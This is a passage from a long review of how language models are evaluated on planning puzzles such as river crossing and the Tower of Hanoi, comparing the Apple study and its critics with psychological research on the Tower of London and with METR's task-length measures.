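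The only way to continue is for all the remaining agents to cross together. With five pairs, the three agents still waiting just fit in the boat, but with six pairs, four are waiting, which is one too many.

The first version of the Apple study nevertheless made the serious mistake of including puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. According to Opus and Lawsen, the automatic scoring counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, so even a model that recognized there was no solution would have scored zero.

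Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles, which barely changed where the collapse begins. They reply that the models already fail with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. The impossible puzzles made the failure look more extensive than the evidence justified, but they can't explain why models failed on smaller ones.

### The three-pair puzzle

Efimova's paper gives a solution for three couples. In Apple's terms, with actors a1, a2 and a3 and their agents A1, A2 and A3, it goes:

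| Crossing | In the boat | On the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 over | a1, a2 |
| 2 | a2 back | a1 |
| 3 | a2, a3 over | a1, a2, a3 |
| 4 | a1 back | a2, a3 |
| 5 | A2, A3 over | a2, a3, A2, A3 |
| 6 | a3, A3 back | a2, A2 |
| 7 | A1, A3 over | a2, A1, A2, A3 |
| 8 | a2 back | A1, A2, A3 |
| 9 | a1, a3 over | a1, a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 10 | a1 back | a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 11 | a1, a2 over | Everyone |

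The sixth crossing looks like a mistake because it takes two people back, leaving only two across, while every other return trip takes back one. It closely resembles a goal-subgoal conflict in a tower task, and a solver who judged progress by counting people on the far bank would avoid it.

Every shortest solution includes this step. In *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) study a close relative of the puzzle in which only the number of each kind of person matters. They list its four shortest solutions, all of which have the same sixth crossing.

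Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule before it reached the step that looks like a retreat. Shojaee and colleagues write in one place that its solutions were valid until move 4, and in another that its first failed move came as early as move 4, but either would be before that step. These early errors fit a misapplied safety rule, as in the two-pair transcript described earlier, better than a failure to work out why people sometimes have to go back.

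### Does boat size explain the conflicting results?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues seem to contradict Apple's findings. From Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with up to 100 pairs, they conclude that what had been the models' weakest puzzle in Apple's study became one of their most reliable strengths. The boat sizes help show how far the two studies really disagree:

| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings needed | Models Apple tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
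|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | Mostly failed | Little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | Mostly failed | Among the hardest |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | Mostly failed | Hardest |
| 6 or more | 3 | Impossible | Scored zero, later removed | Not tested |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | Not tested | Reliably solved |

The number of crossings doesn't rise steadily with the number of pairs. Four pairs need fewer crossings than three because their boat is bigger, and five pairs need the same number as three. Opus and Lawsen's estimate of about 4N crossings is therefore much too high for five pairs. A graph of accuracy against N presents the puzzles as successive steps in difficulty, although the size of the boat and the structure of the puzzle also change.

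For the largest puzzles, boat size does explain the conflict. A boat for four allows the shuttle described earlier, in which two pairs cross and one returns. Spahn and Zeilberger calculate that this takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs. Each extra pair adds the same two trips, much as extra disks in the Tower of Hanoi add more moves of the same kind. Gemini's success with 100 pairs shows that it found and carried out this routine, but that success is not evidence that Gemini could search for a solution when no routine was available.

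The shuttle result is still useful evidence about length. If Gemini completed the 197 crossings nine times out of ten, its error rate would be about one in 1,900 crossings. At that rate, it would complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower about 87 per cent of the time. Yet it consistently failed at eight disks, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time. Each Hanoi move must therefore have been harder for Gemini to get right than each shuttle crossing.

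With four or five pairs, the two studies largely agree. Gemini also used the most tokens on these puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that these puzzles are hard because few routes work and a small mistake rules out success, while smaller and larger puzzles are more forgiving. But they count puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as more forgiving, although by their own rule those puzzles have no solution. Their data support the simpler explanation that the boat for four removes the bottleneck.

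Boat size can't explain the results for three pairs, because both studies used a boat for two. The studies tested different models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been better at this puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also made small changes to Apple's prompts.

Familiarity is another possibility, since three pairs is the classic size. Spahn and Zeilberger's version, with three missionaries and three cannibals, is a famous puzzle and an old example in AI. But its solution doesn't transfer automatically to Apple's version. At the fifth crossing, any two missionaries can get into the boat, whereas in Apple's version they have to be the agents of the two actors already across. A model that remembered the missionaries' solution but chose the wrong two agents would break the rule there, close to where Claude's errors began.

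Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. One test would be to give Claude and Gemini the same prompts for both versions of the three-pair puzzle. If Claude solved the missionaries version but failed with actors and agents, its problem would be keeping track of who belongs with whom, since the two versions need the same number and pattern of crossings.

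## Why do models think less as puzzles get harder?

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size. In most of their experiments, the models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse, and then used fewer as the puzzles grew further. The fall was most pronounced in o3-mini and less severe in Claude. The researchers show the token counts only as graphs, but they report that the models were mostly well below their output limits when they cut back, leaving room to think longer.

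Thinking tokens are a rough measure of thought, partly because Apple prompted models to list every move of each draft solution. A model that doesn't draft a ten-disk solution uses about 10,000 fewer tokens, even if it does just as much reasoning to find a method.

The averages also combine right and wrong answers. If successful attempts involve more thinking than failed ones, the average will drop as successes become rarer, even if neither kind of attempt gets shorter. This could explain a fall just before the collapse, but not one that continues after every attempt fails.

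### A limit on reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues interpret the decline in thinking as a sign that reasoning models can't make use of extra thinking beyond a certain difficulty. Three months earlier, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) had found something similar in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*. They used Tents, a logic puzzle on a grid that contains some trees. The solver places one tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch and each row and column has the required number of tents. A known method solves it in time proportional to the size of the grid.

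Estermann and Wattenhofer tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. No model solved a grid of more than 100 squares. O3-mini's token use peaked at about that size and then declined, which they call a possible "frustration" effect.

The other three models showed no such decline, although they also failed on the larger grids. QwQ already struggled with grids of more than about 25 squares. A model can therefore fail completely without thinking less. The models that Monti and colleagues tested on long corridors sometimes repeated one line of thought until they reached the output limit. A limit on reasoning explains the wrong answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model stops early instead of continuing.

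The pattern is not confined to puzzles or to the models of 2025. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty and counts tokens separately for failed attempts, which removes the problem of averaging successes with failures:

| Model | Average tokens per failed attempt, easiest level | Average tokens per failed attempt, hardest level |
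|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 19,900 |

These are drops of roughly 27 to 36 per cent. The models also switched strategies more often per 1,000 tokens, so the study suggests that they gave up on each approach sooner. But Kimi K2.6 wrote more on the hardest problems, averaging 64,100 tokens compared with 59,200 on the easiest, counting both successes and failures.

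### A habit learned in training

The economist Kevin Bryan thinks Apple may have measured a choice the developers made. In comments quoted in *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems*, he argues that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, teaches models to avoid excessive computation. Companies don't want a model to spend thousands of tokens on a simple question.

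A made-up scoring rule shows how this could produce the rise and fall. Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. On a medium puzzle, 10,000 more tokens might raise the chance of success from 40 to 70 per cent, which adds 0.3 points on average, for a penalty of 0.1. On a very hard puzzle, the same number of extra tokens might raise the chance from 0 to 2 per cent, which adds only 0.02 points for the same penalty. A model trained this way would think longer as puzzles got harder, then stop early once the puzzles were hard enough.

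But in this example the model gives up because more thinking would barely help, so both the habit and the limit are present. To tell them apart, we need to know what happens when a model thinks for longer than usual.

Estermann and Wattenhofer compared o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At higher settings, its token use rose more steeply with grid size. High effort also let it solve larger grids, though it spent extra tokens on small grids that it could already solve at lower settings. Some failures at the lower settings therefore came from thinking too little. But even at high effort it solved no grid larger than 10 by 10, and Apple saw thinking tokens fall on harder puzzles at both the medium and high settings.

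Bryan goes further, claiming that performance rises with the number of tokens on nearly every kind of problem anyone has tried. Bryan doesn't name the benchmarks behind this claim, and there are exceptions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. On two sets of questions, raising the reasoning effort made no significant difference. The study concludes that long thinking hurts performance on the most complex questions and makes little difference on easier ones.

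More thinking did not reliably help on Apple's largest puzzles either. Thinking models usually got further into a solution before their first error than ordinary models, which do no separate thinking. But on puzzles where both kinds scored zero, such as towers of eight or more disks, the ordinary models sometimes got further. This suggests that thinking too briefly was not the only reason the thinking models failed there.

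### Misjudged budgets and long lists

A model might also stop early because it underestimates how many tokens it can use. Apple's prompts don't mention the 64,000-token limit, so a model had to estimate it unless it got this information some other way.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke found a possible example when he tried some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model correctly worked out that the solution takes 1,023 moves. It then wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and began looking for a systematic method. But the list would have taken only about a sixth of the budget. R1 may have underestimated its budget, predicted that it would probably make a mistake in so many moves, or repeated something people say about long lists. Goedecke argues that the point at which models give up may not be fixed, in which case different training or instructions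 could change it.

R1's remark also fits a more favourable explanation, which is that it's reasonable not to list a thousand moves when a short description of the method would do. Opus and Lawsen's example of an answer that ended with "I'll stop here" suggests the same thing. But only R1's remark came during thinking, so it might help explain why thinking tokens fall. The other model stopped partway through its answer, which is weak evidence of how long it had thought.

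Reluctance to write long lists can't be the whole explanation. Shojaee and colleagues tested three models on four puzzles, and in most of their experiments the models eventually thought less as the puzzles got harder. Only three of the 12 combinations involve the Tower of Hanoi, so this must also have happened on puzzles where models collapse at much shorter solutions. O3-mini's decline on Tents is even harder to explain this way, because the prompt asked only for the completed grid, which is 121 digits for an 11-by-11 puzzle.

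Outright refusals are also unlikely to explain many of Apple's recorded failures, because the team's format filter should have excluded answers with no move list. But a partial list could have passed the filter, as could a careless one from a model that had already concluded it couldn't produce the full solution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues largely removed the need for long lists by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. Total tokens still fell from eight disks upwards. But they ended each trial at the first mistake, so a trial that failed early had fewer requests and used fewer tokens, even if the model used just as many per request. They consider tokens per request a better measure of effort. On towers the model could still solve, that figure rose with the number of disks.

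Researchers could test this directly by telling a model how many tokens it has, asking it to write the full list however long it gets, and comparing the results with those from the original prompt. If both thinking and accuracy rose, the model had probably been misjudging its budget or avoiding the list. If it thought for longer but still failed at the same puzzle size, a limit on its ability would be the more likely explanation. Nobody seems to have run this test on Apple's puzzles.

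### How long people think before they move

Psychologists use a similar measure, the time a person takes before the first move, and have found it hard to interpret. Their studies are only about people, but unlike the Apple team, they could tell their subjects to plan for longer and see what happened.

In 1990, Adrian Owen and colleagues gave a computerized Tower of London to 26 patients who had had frontal-lobe surgery. *Planning and problem solving* (Unterrainer and Owen, 2006) reports that the patients needed more moves than healthy people of similar age and IQ and found fewer perfect solutions. The patients took a normal amount of time before the first move but spent longer thinking afterwards. Owen's group assumed that they had started with an inadequate plan and needed the extra time to fix it.

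In that version, people could start moving the balls and work out the rest as they went. Owen, Sahakian and colleagues (1995), in *Dopamine-Dependent Frontostriatal Planning Deficits in Early Parkinson's Disease*, prevented this by not letting people move the balls. People looked at the start and goal arrangements, worked out the shortest solution in their heads, and touched a number from 1 to 5 to show how many moves it took.

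Healthy people thought for about twice as long on four- and five-move problems in the new version as others had in the older version in a 1992 study. The extra time probably reflects more planning, but the new version also required more searching because it no longer gave the number of moves in the best solution.

The study included patients with frontal-lobe damage and three groups with Parkinson's disease, and compared each group with healthy people:

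| Patients | Accuracy | Time taken to reach a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 with frontal-lobe damage | Worse on four and five moves | No significant difference |
| 20 with mild Parkinson's disease, on medication | No significant difference | Slower on four and five moves |
| 22 with mild Parkinson's disease, not yet on medication | Worse on three and five moves | Slower on five moves |
| 14 with severe Parkinson's disease, on medication | Worse on four and five moves | Slower on five moves |

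Time and accuracy do not always change together. The frontal patients made more mistakes without taking significantly more or less time, and the medicated patients with mild Parkinson's disease took longer without making more mistakes. Among the healthy people, those who thought for longer were not significantly more accurate.

Unterrainer and Owen conclude from frontal patients' results that the patients act impulsively, answering before they have found a solution. The timing data are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Owen and colleagues measured thinking time only on problems that people got right at the first attempt. If the patients rushed some problems and got them wrong, those times would not appear in the results.

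### Does planning for longer help?

In *Mental planning and the Tower of London task*, Phillips and colleagues (2001) told some people to make a full mental plan before moving and gave others no specific instructions about planning. The first group spent much longer planning but solved the problems no more efficiently.

In a second experiment, Phillips and colleagues tested whether people could identify positions they would pass through on the best route. Most could plan accurately up to two subgoals ahead, but not three. People who made an efficient plan did not carry out the solution any better. Phillips and colleagues therefore question what kind of planning the Tower of London involves. People may plan the first part, carry it out, and then plan the next, in which case extra time at the start would help little.

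Unterrainer and Owen report that a 2003 study by Unterrainer and colleagues found a different result: people who had to plan fully before moving solved significantly more problems than people who started moving immediately. People also did better when they knew the minimum number of moves, which had made no difference in the study by Phillips and colleagues. Practice also mattered, as people who began without this information improved when they later received it, while those who had it from the start stayed at the same level.

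The studies may disagree about planning because they used different comparison groups. Phillips and colleagues compared people told to plan with people free to plan as much or as little as they liked. Unterrainer and colleagues compared people told to plan with people who began moving at once. Both results would make sense if some planning helps but people already do about as much as is useful without being told to. The puzzles also differed. Phillips and colleagues used pegs of equal length and more disks, which allow longer solutions, while Unterrainer and Owen favour Shallice's original version.

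Ward and Allport and a 2004 study by Unterrainer's group both found that people who planned longer did better. But careful people may both take more time and make better plans, so this doesn't show that the extra time caused the better results. Comparisons between models have the same weakness if one model both thinks more and scores higher.

### What thinking tokens leave out

A count of thinking tokens can also miss planning in language models. These tokens correspond roughly to the time before a person's first move, so they leave out any work a model does while writing its answer, when it may choose moves one at a time. Ordinary models solved Apple's small puzzles without producing any thinking tokens.

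A token count can overstate planning as well. Claude solved a two-disk tower and then repeated the solution six times, partly because it thought the goal description contained a typo. It later rechecked the answer because it recalled that the problem asked for the minimum number of moves. These checks may have been sensible, but they used more tokens without adding to the three-move plan.

Researchers could adapt the second experiment by Phillips and colleagues to measure planning more directly. They could show a model several positions from an unfamiliar tower problem and ask which ones lie on the shortest route to the goal. The answer would be short at any puzzle size, and it would show how far ahead the model could work out the route, regardless of how many tokens it used.

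## Do puzzle scores agree with other measures of planning?

If a tower task measures planning, people who do well on it should also do well on other planning tests and, to some extent, at planning in daily life. Psychologists have looked for this convergent evidence and found little.

### Four tests of planning

Kafer and Hunter (1997) gave 130 adults four tests meant to measure planning, including the Tower of London. They found no statistical model that explained the scores by a single planning ability and fitted the data acceptably.

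If planning ability is the only thing a set of tests has in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with planning ability. Suppose those correlations are .7, .6, .5 and .4 for tests A, B, C and D. Then A and B correlate .42, C and D correlate .20, and multiplying the two gives .084. Pairing A with C and B with D gives the same product (.35 × .24), as does pairing A with D and B with C (.28 × .30). If the correlations between real scores depart far from this pattern, the tests don't share just one ability.

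The result doesn't show which test, if any, is at fault. One of the four might measure planning well and the others badly, or planning might be several abilities. It's also possible that nearly all 130 people planned competently, in which case most of the differences in their scores would have come from something else, such as memory or speed.

In a factor analysis by Unterrainer and colleagues (2004), the Tower of London formed a factor of its own, separate from the other tests people took. This is discriminant evidence, because it suggests that the tower measures something the other tests don't. That could be planning or skill at moving balls between pegs. To tell which, researchers need a second planning test that falls on the same factor, but Kafer and Hunter could not find a common factor for their four planning tests. The two studies are compatible if the Tower of London measures a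 distinct ability that other supposed planning tests mostly miss.

Even the two tower tests may not measure the same thing. *A comparison of performance on the Towers of London and Hanoi* (2004) concludes that they are not interchangeable, even in young children. Different scores from a single tower test can also measure different things. In 270 people who took the Delis–Kaplan version, the time before the first move, the number of extra moves and the number of broken rules formed three separate factors.

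Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues (2025), in *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task*, cite work by Li and colleagues on Sokoban, a box-pushing game. People who spent a larger share of their Sokoban solving time before the first move solved more Sokoban puzzles and also did better on the Tower of London. This is convergent evidence, though both tasks are puzzles about moving objects in a small space.

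### How reliable is a tower score?

A test can't agree well with another test if its own problems give inconsistent results. Psychologists often measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who do well on some of a test's problems also do well on the rest, and close to 0 when they don't. Early versions of the Tower of London had low alphas. Most of the figures below come from *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* (Unterrainer, Rahm and colleagues, 2019). The range of .33 to .60 comes from a study by Michalec and colleagues, as reported in *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* (Rajabi, Kamran and Joukar KamalAbadi, 2022).

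| Version of the Tower of London | Problems | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Shallice's original set | 12 | .25 in one study, .33 to .60 in another |
| Set chosen from a larger pool | 30 | .79 |
| Set based on an analysis of problem structure | 32 | .69 |
| Freiburg version | 24 | .73 |

Unterrainer and colleagues then tested the Freiburg version on 7,703 German adults aged 40 to 80 and again found reliability above .70.

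Longer tests are usually more reliable, but length explains only part of the improvement. By the standard formula, doubling a 12-problem test with an alpha of .25 should raise alpha to only .40, not .73. The choice of problems must have helped, although the studies also tested different people. Unterrainer and colleagues suggest that longer sets are also more reliable because people are still working out a strategy on the early problems. Those problems may therefore test something different from the later ones, and a short test ends before the strategy has settled.

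Low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If planning on the tower has a true correlation of .60 with planning on another test, and the other test has a reliability of .80, the observed correlation would be about .27 with the original 12 problems and .46 with the Freiburg version. Some of the weak correlations in older studies may therefore be due to the low reliability of the tower test.

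Unreliability can't fully explain Kafer and Hunter's result. Random error in test A lowers all of its correlations by the same proportion, so the three products in the example stay equal. A single-ability model should still fit, with smaller values. Unreliability could make the correlations too small for any model to explain much, but it doesn't by itself create a conflicting pattern.

A second kind of reliability is whether people get similar scores when they take the test again. According to Schumacher and colleagues, the number of problems solved in the fewest moves has moderate or adequate stability in most studies and low stability in a few. In one sample of healthy young adults tested a week apart, the correlation was .74. The time before the first move is less reliable. Its stability was no higher than .50 in two studies of young adults, although it was above .80 in a study of older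 people. All three studies had fewer than 30 participants.

Familiarity is one likely cause, because people speed up the second time whether or not they plan better. Schumacher and colleagues therefore propose dividing the time before the first move by the total time for the problem. Someone who thinks for ten seconds and then moves for ten seconds scores 50 per cent, and still scores 50 per cent if practice halves both times. In 179 healthy young adults, this index was more stable than either time alone and more closely related to accuracy than thinking time was. It was lower in patients with stroke or Parkinson's disease than in healthy people, but not in patients with mild cognitive impairment.

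Tower scores separate patients from healthy people. Schumacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 24 comparisons in which the groups' accuracy differed by an average of 1.43 standard deviations, a very large gap. But brain disease can impair memory, attention and speed as well as planning, so a test of any of these might also separate the groups.

### Planning a household's finances

A test can be reliable and still miss the kind of planning people need in life. Goel and Grafman, who had argued that errors on the Tower of Hanoi did not show a planning deficit, addressed this problem with three other researchers in 1997. The group made two criticisms of the tower.

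The first argument is that looking ahead is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the puzzle. The strategies people use can run as simple programs that never search several moves ahead, and solvers can fail however far ahead they look unless they see the "trick", the move that seems to go backwards. The claim about sufficiency is weaker because it applies only to solvers with limited foresight, which includes most people. Someone who could trace every line of play seven moves deep would solve the three-disk puzzle without any trick.

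The second complaint is that the tower task is well structured, with an exact starting position, an exact goal and a fixed list of legal moves. Real planning problems usually leave some of this open. Someone designing a toy aeroplane, for example, has to decide what to make it from, how big it should be and whether it needs to fly. Many real constraints are also negotiable, unlike the rules of a puzzle or a game such as chess.

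To test planning of this kind, Goel and colleagues asked people to help a young couple with their finances. The couple wanted to balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. Ten men with damage to the prefrontal cortex and ten healthy people of similar age and education talked aloud as they worked, with no time limit. The researchers divided the recordings into single statements and classified each one:

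| Measure | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Statements spent working out what the problem was | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| Statements spent solving it | 58.9% | 47.4% |
| Statements spent on the final details of the plan | 17.8% | 7.0% |
| Goals actively pursued | 95% | 58% |
| People who considered increasing the couple's income | 90% | 50% |

The patients concentrated on the couple's immediate problems and gave less attention to each later goal. One tried to eliminate housing costs and said, "I know a place that sells tents cheap." From one statement to the next, however, the patients proposed, evaluated and revised ideas much as healthy people did. Their difficulties appeared only over a period of minutes. They tended to stop before the plan was complete, apparently believing it was finished.

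A well-structured puzzle can't reveal this last problem, because the goal arrangement shows when the solver is done. Yet Goel and colleagues don't attribute the patients' difficulty to a planning deficit either, but to four other problems: trouble retrieving knowledge of how events normally unfold, generalizing from particular cases, and changing perspective, and poor judgment of when a plan is good enough. They think these would hamper patients on any open-ended problem, whether or not it involved planning. The more realistic task therefore has a task-impurity problem too.

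The study also gives a little evidence on whether tower scores predict realistic planning. The patients averaged 855 points on the Tower of Hanoi and the healthy people 1,323, so the group that did worse on the tower also did worse on the financial task. Within the patient group, Goel and colleagues compared the better and worse performers on the tower and a card-sorting test. But four of the five better performers also had high IQs, so the comparison could not separate tower performance from general intelligence. The patients with higher IQs divided their statements between understanding the problem and solving it in about the same proportions as healthy people. The study had only ten patients, and none with damage elsewhere in the brain, so it provides little further evidence on this question.

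### When every test agrees

People's scores on different planning tests correlate too weakly to suggest a single planning ability. With language models the problem is almost the opposite, because their scores correlate even across tests meant to measure quite different things.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and using tools. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in scores. Every benchmark correlated strongly with that factor. The correlations ranged from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to .94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

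None of the ten benchmarks was a tower task or a dedicated test of planning, so the analysis doesn't show that models lack a separate planning ability. But the general factor does make such an ability harder to demonstrate. Suppose scores on a new puzzle correlate .85 with the general factor, and scores on a realistic planning task correlate .80 with it. The two tasks would then correlate .68 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. That correlation would show only that better models do better at both tasks. Evidence that the puzzle measures planning would have to be a correlation clearly above .68, or a puzzle score that predicts realistic planning among models of similar general ability. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for tower scores.

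The general factor may also be strong partly because of which models were tested. A sample that mixes small, old models with large, new ones is like a group of people that includes both young children and adults. Almost any two tests would correlate in such a group, because the adults would do better on everything. Differences between abilities might be easier to see among the leading models alone.

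Haznitrama and colleagues wanted to test more basic abilities, so they adapted three neuropsychological tests and gave them to ten models. The tests were Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern puzzles; a spatial working memory test that hides tokens in boxes; and the card-sorting test with a changing hidden rule. The models' average scores on these tests correlated .86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be between .50 and .97.

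On card sorting, eight of the ten models beat the benchmark's human baseline in the easier text version, whereas the small models that de Langis and colleagues tested had done very badly on a similar task. Haznitrama and colleagues calculated the baseline instead of measuring it in people. They assumed that a healthy person makes two wrong guesses before finding each rule and then gives five right answers.

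The format of a test greatly affected scores. Grok 4.1 Fast scored a perfect 1.0 on the easier working-memory test when it read about the boxes in text, but 0.014 when it saw them as an image, although the logic of the task was the same. The model probably could not tell which box was which in the image, but that score alone could suggest that it had almost no working memory. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that a test validated on people must be validated again on models, the same point Messick made about new groups of people.

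### Long tasks and tall towers

A puzzle score might still be useful if it predicted how well a model handles long, practical tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes a measure of this called a time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then give the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people rather than the model.

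*The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's head, Beth Barnes, put the time horizon of then-current models at about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

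METR's newest results can't be compared directly with the collapse at eight disks, because they come from different models and no comparable tower scores are available for the newest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple tested, was among the leading models of March 2025. If its horizon was close to an hour, it should have completed well over half of all 15-minute tasks. Someone who knew the method and took three seconds a move would need about 13 minutes for the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower, which Claude almost always failed. The tower therefore seems to have been much harder for Claude than ordinary software work that takes a person about as long.

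GPT-5 and Grok 4, two slightly later models, can be compared more closely. In the addition test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 lasted almost six times as long as Grok 4. Its METR time horizon was only about a quarter longer, at 2 hours 17 minutes against 1 hour 50 minutes, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025) in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform*. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the addition test required a success rate of 80 per cent and the horizons 50 per cent. Still, the number of simple steps a model can carry out without a slip seems to be a poor guide to how long a practical task it can handle.

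A model can also do poorly on tower puzzles even though a closely related model solves many other planning problems. GPT-5 Pro failed on the taller towers set by Utsho and colleagues, while GPT-5 solved more than half of the planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues generated.

The horizons suggest that GPT-5 fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length. For an 80 per cent chance of success, its horizon drops to 25 minutes. If the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time, the horizon would drop only to about 44 minutes.

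### Tools and familiar work

Apple's defenders can reasonably reply that a time horizon measures a model together with its tools, so a puzzle without tools could reveal a weakness that the tools cover up. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where an agent can run code, keep notes in files and test its work as it goes. Such tools can matter a lot, since the leading models could rarely solve the long circuit problems described earlier without a code interpreter.

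Success on software tasks may also depend on practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies train their models heavily in these areas, partly because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, and suggests that recent training had not focused on that setup. It also warns that about a year of earlier data for that test was too little to detect a change with confidence.

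This reply justifies testing models without tools, but it doesn't show that the missing ability is planning. It could just as easily be accurate execution, given the earlier experiments. River Crossing and newly generated Sokoban levels are also better than the Tower of Hanoi for testing models on unfamiliar problems.

Tools help most with problems that have exact rules and a clear goal, because a program can search for the solution. They help much less when the hard part is deciding what counts as a good solution, as with the couple's finances. METR's latest update included a few tasks of that kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

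Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that rank highest on its general capability index. These failures fit Goel's view that open-ended problems require something that well-defined ones don't. They may have little to do with the failures on tall towers, since a short program can solve a tower of any height, but no such program exists for deciding which research is worth doing.
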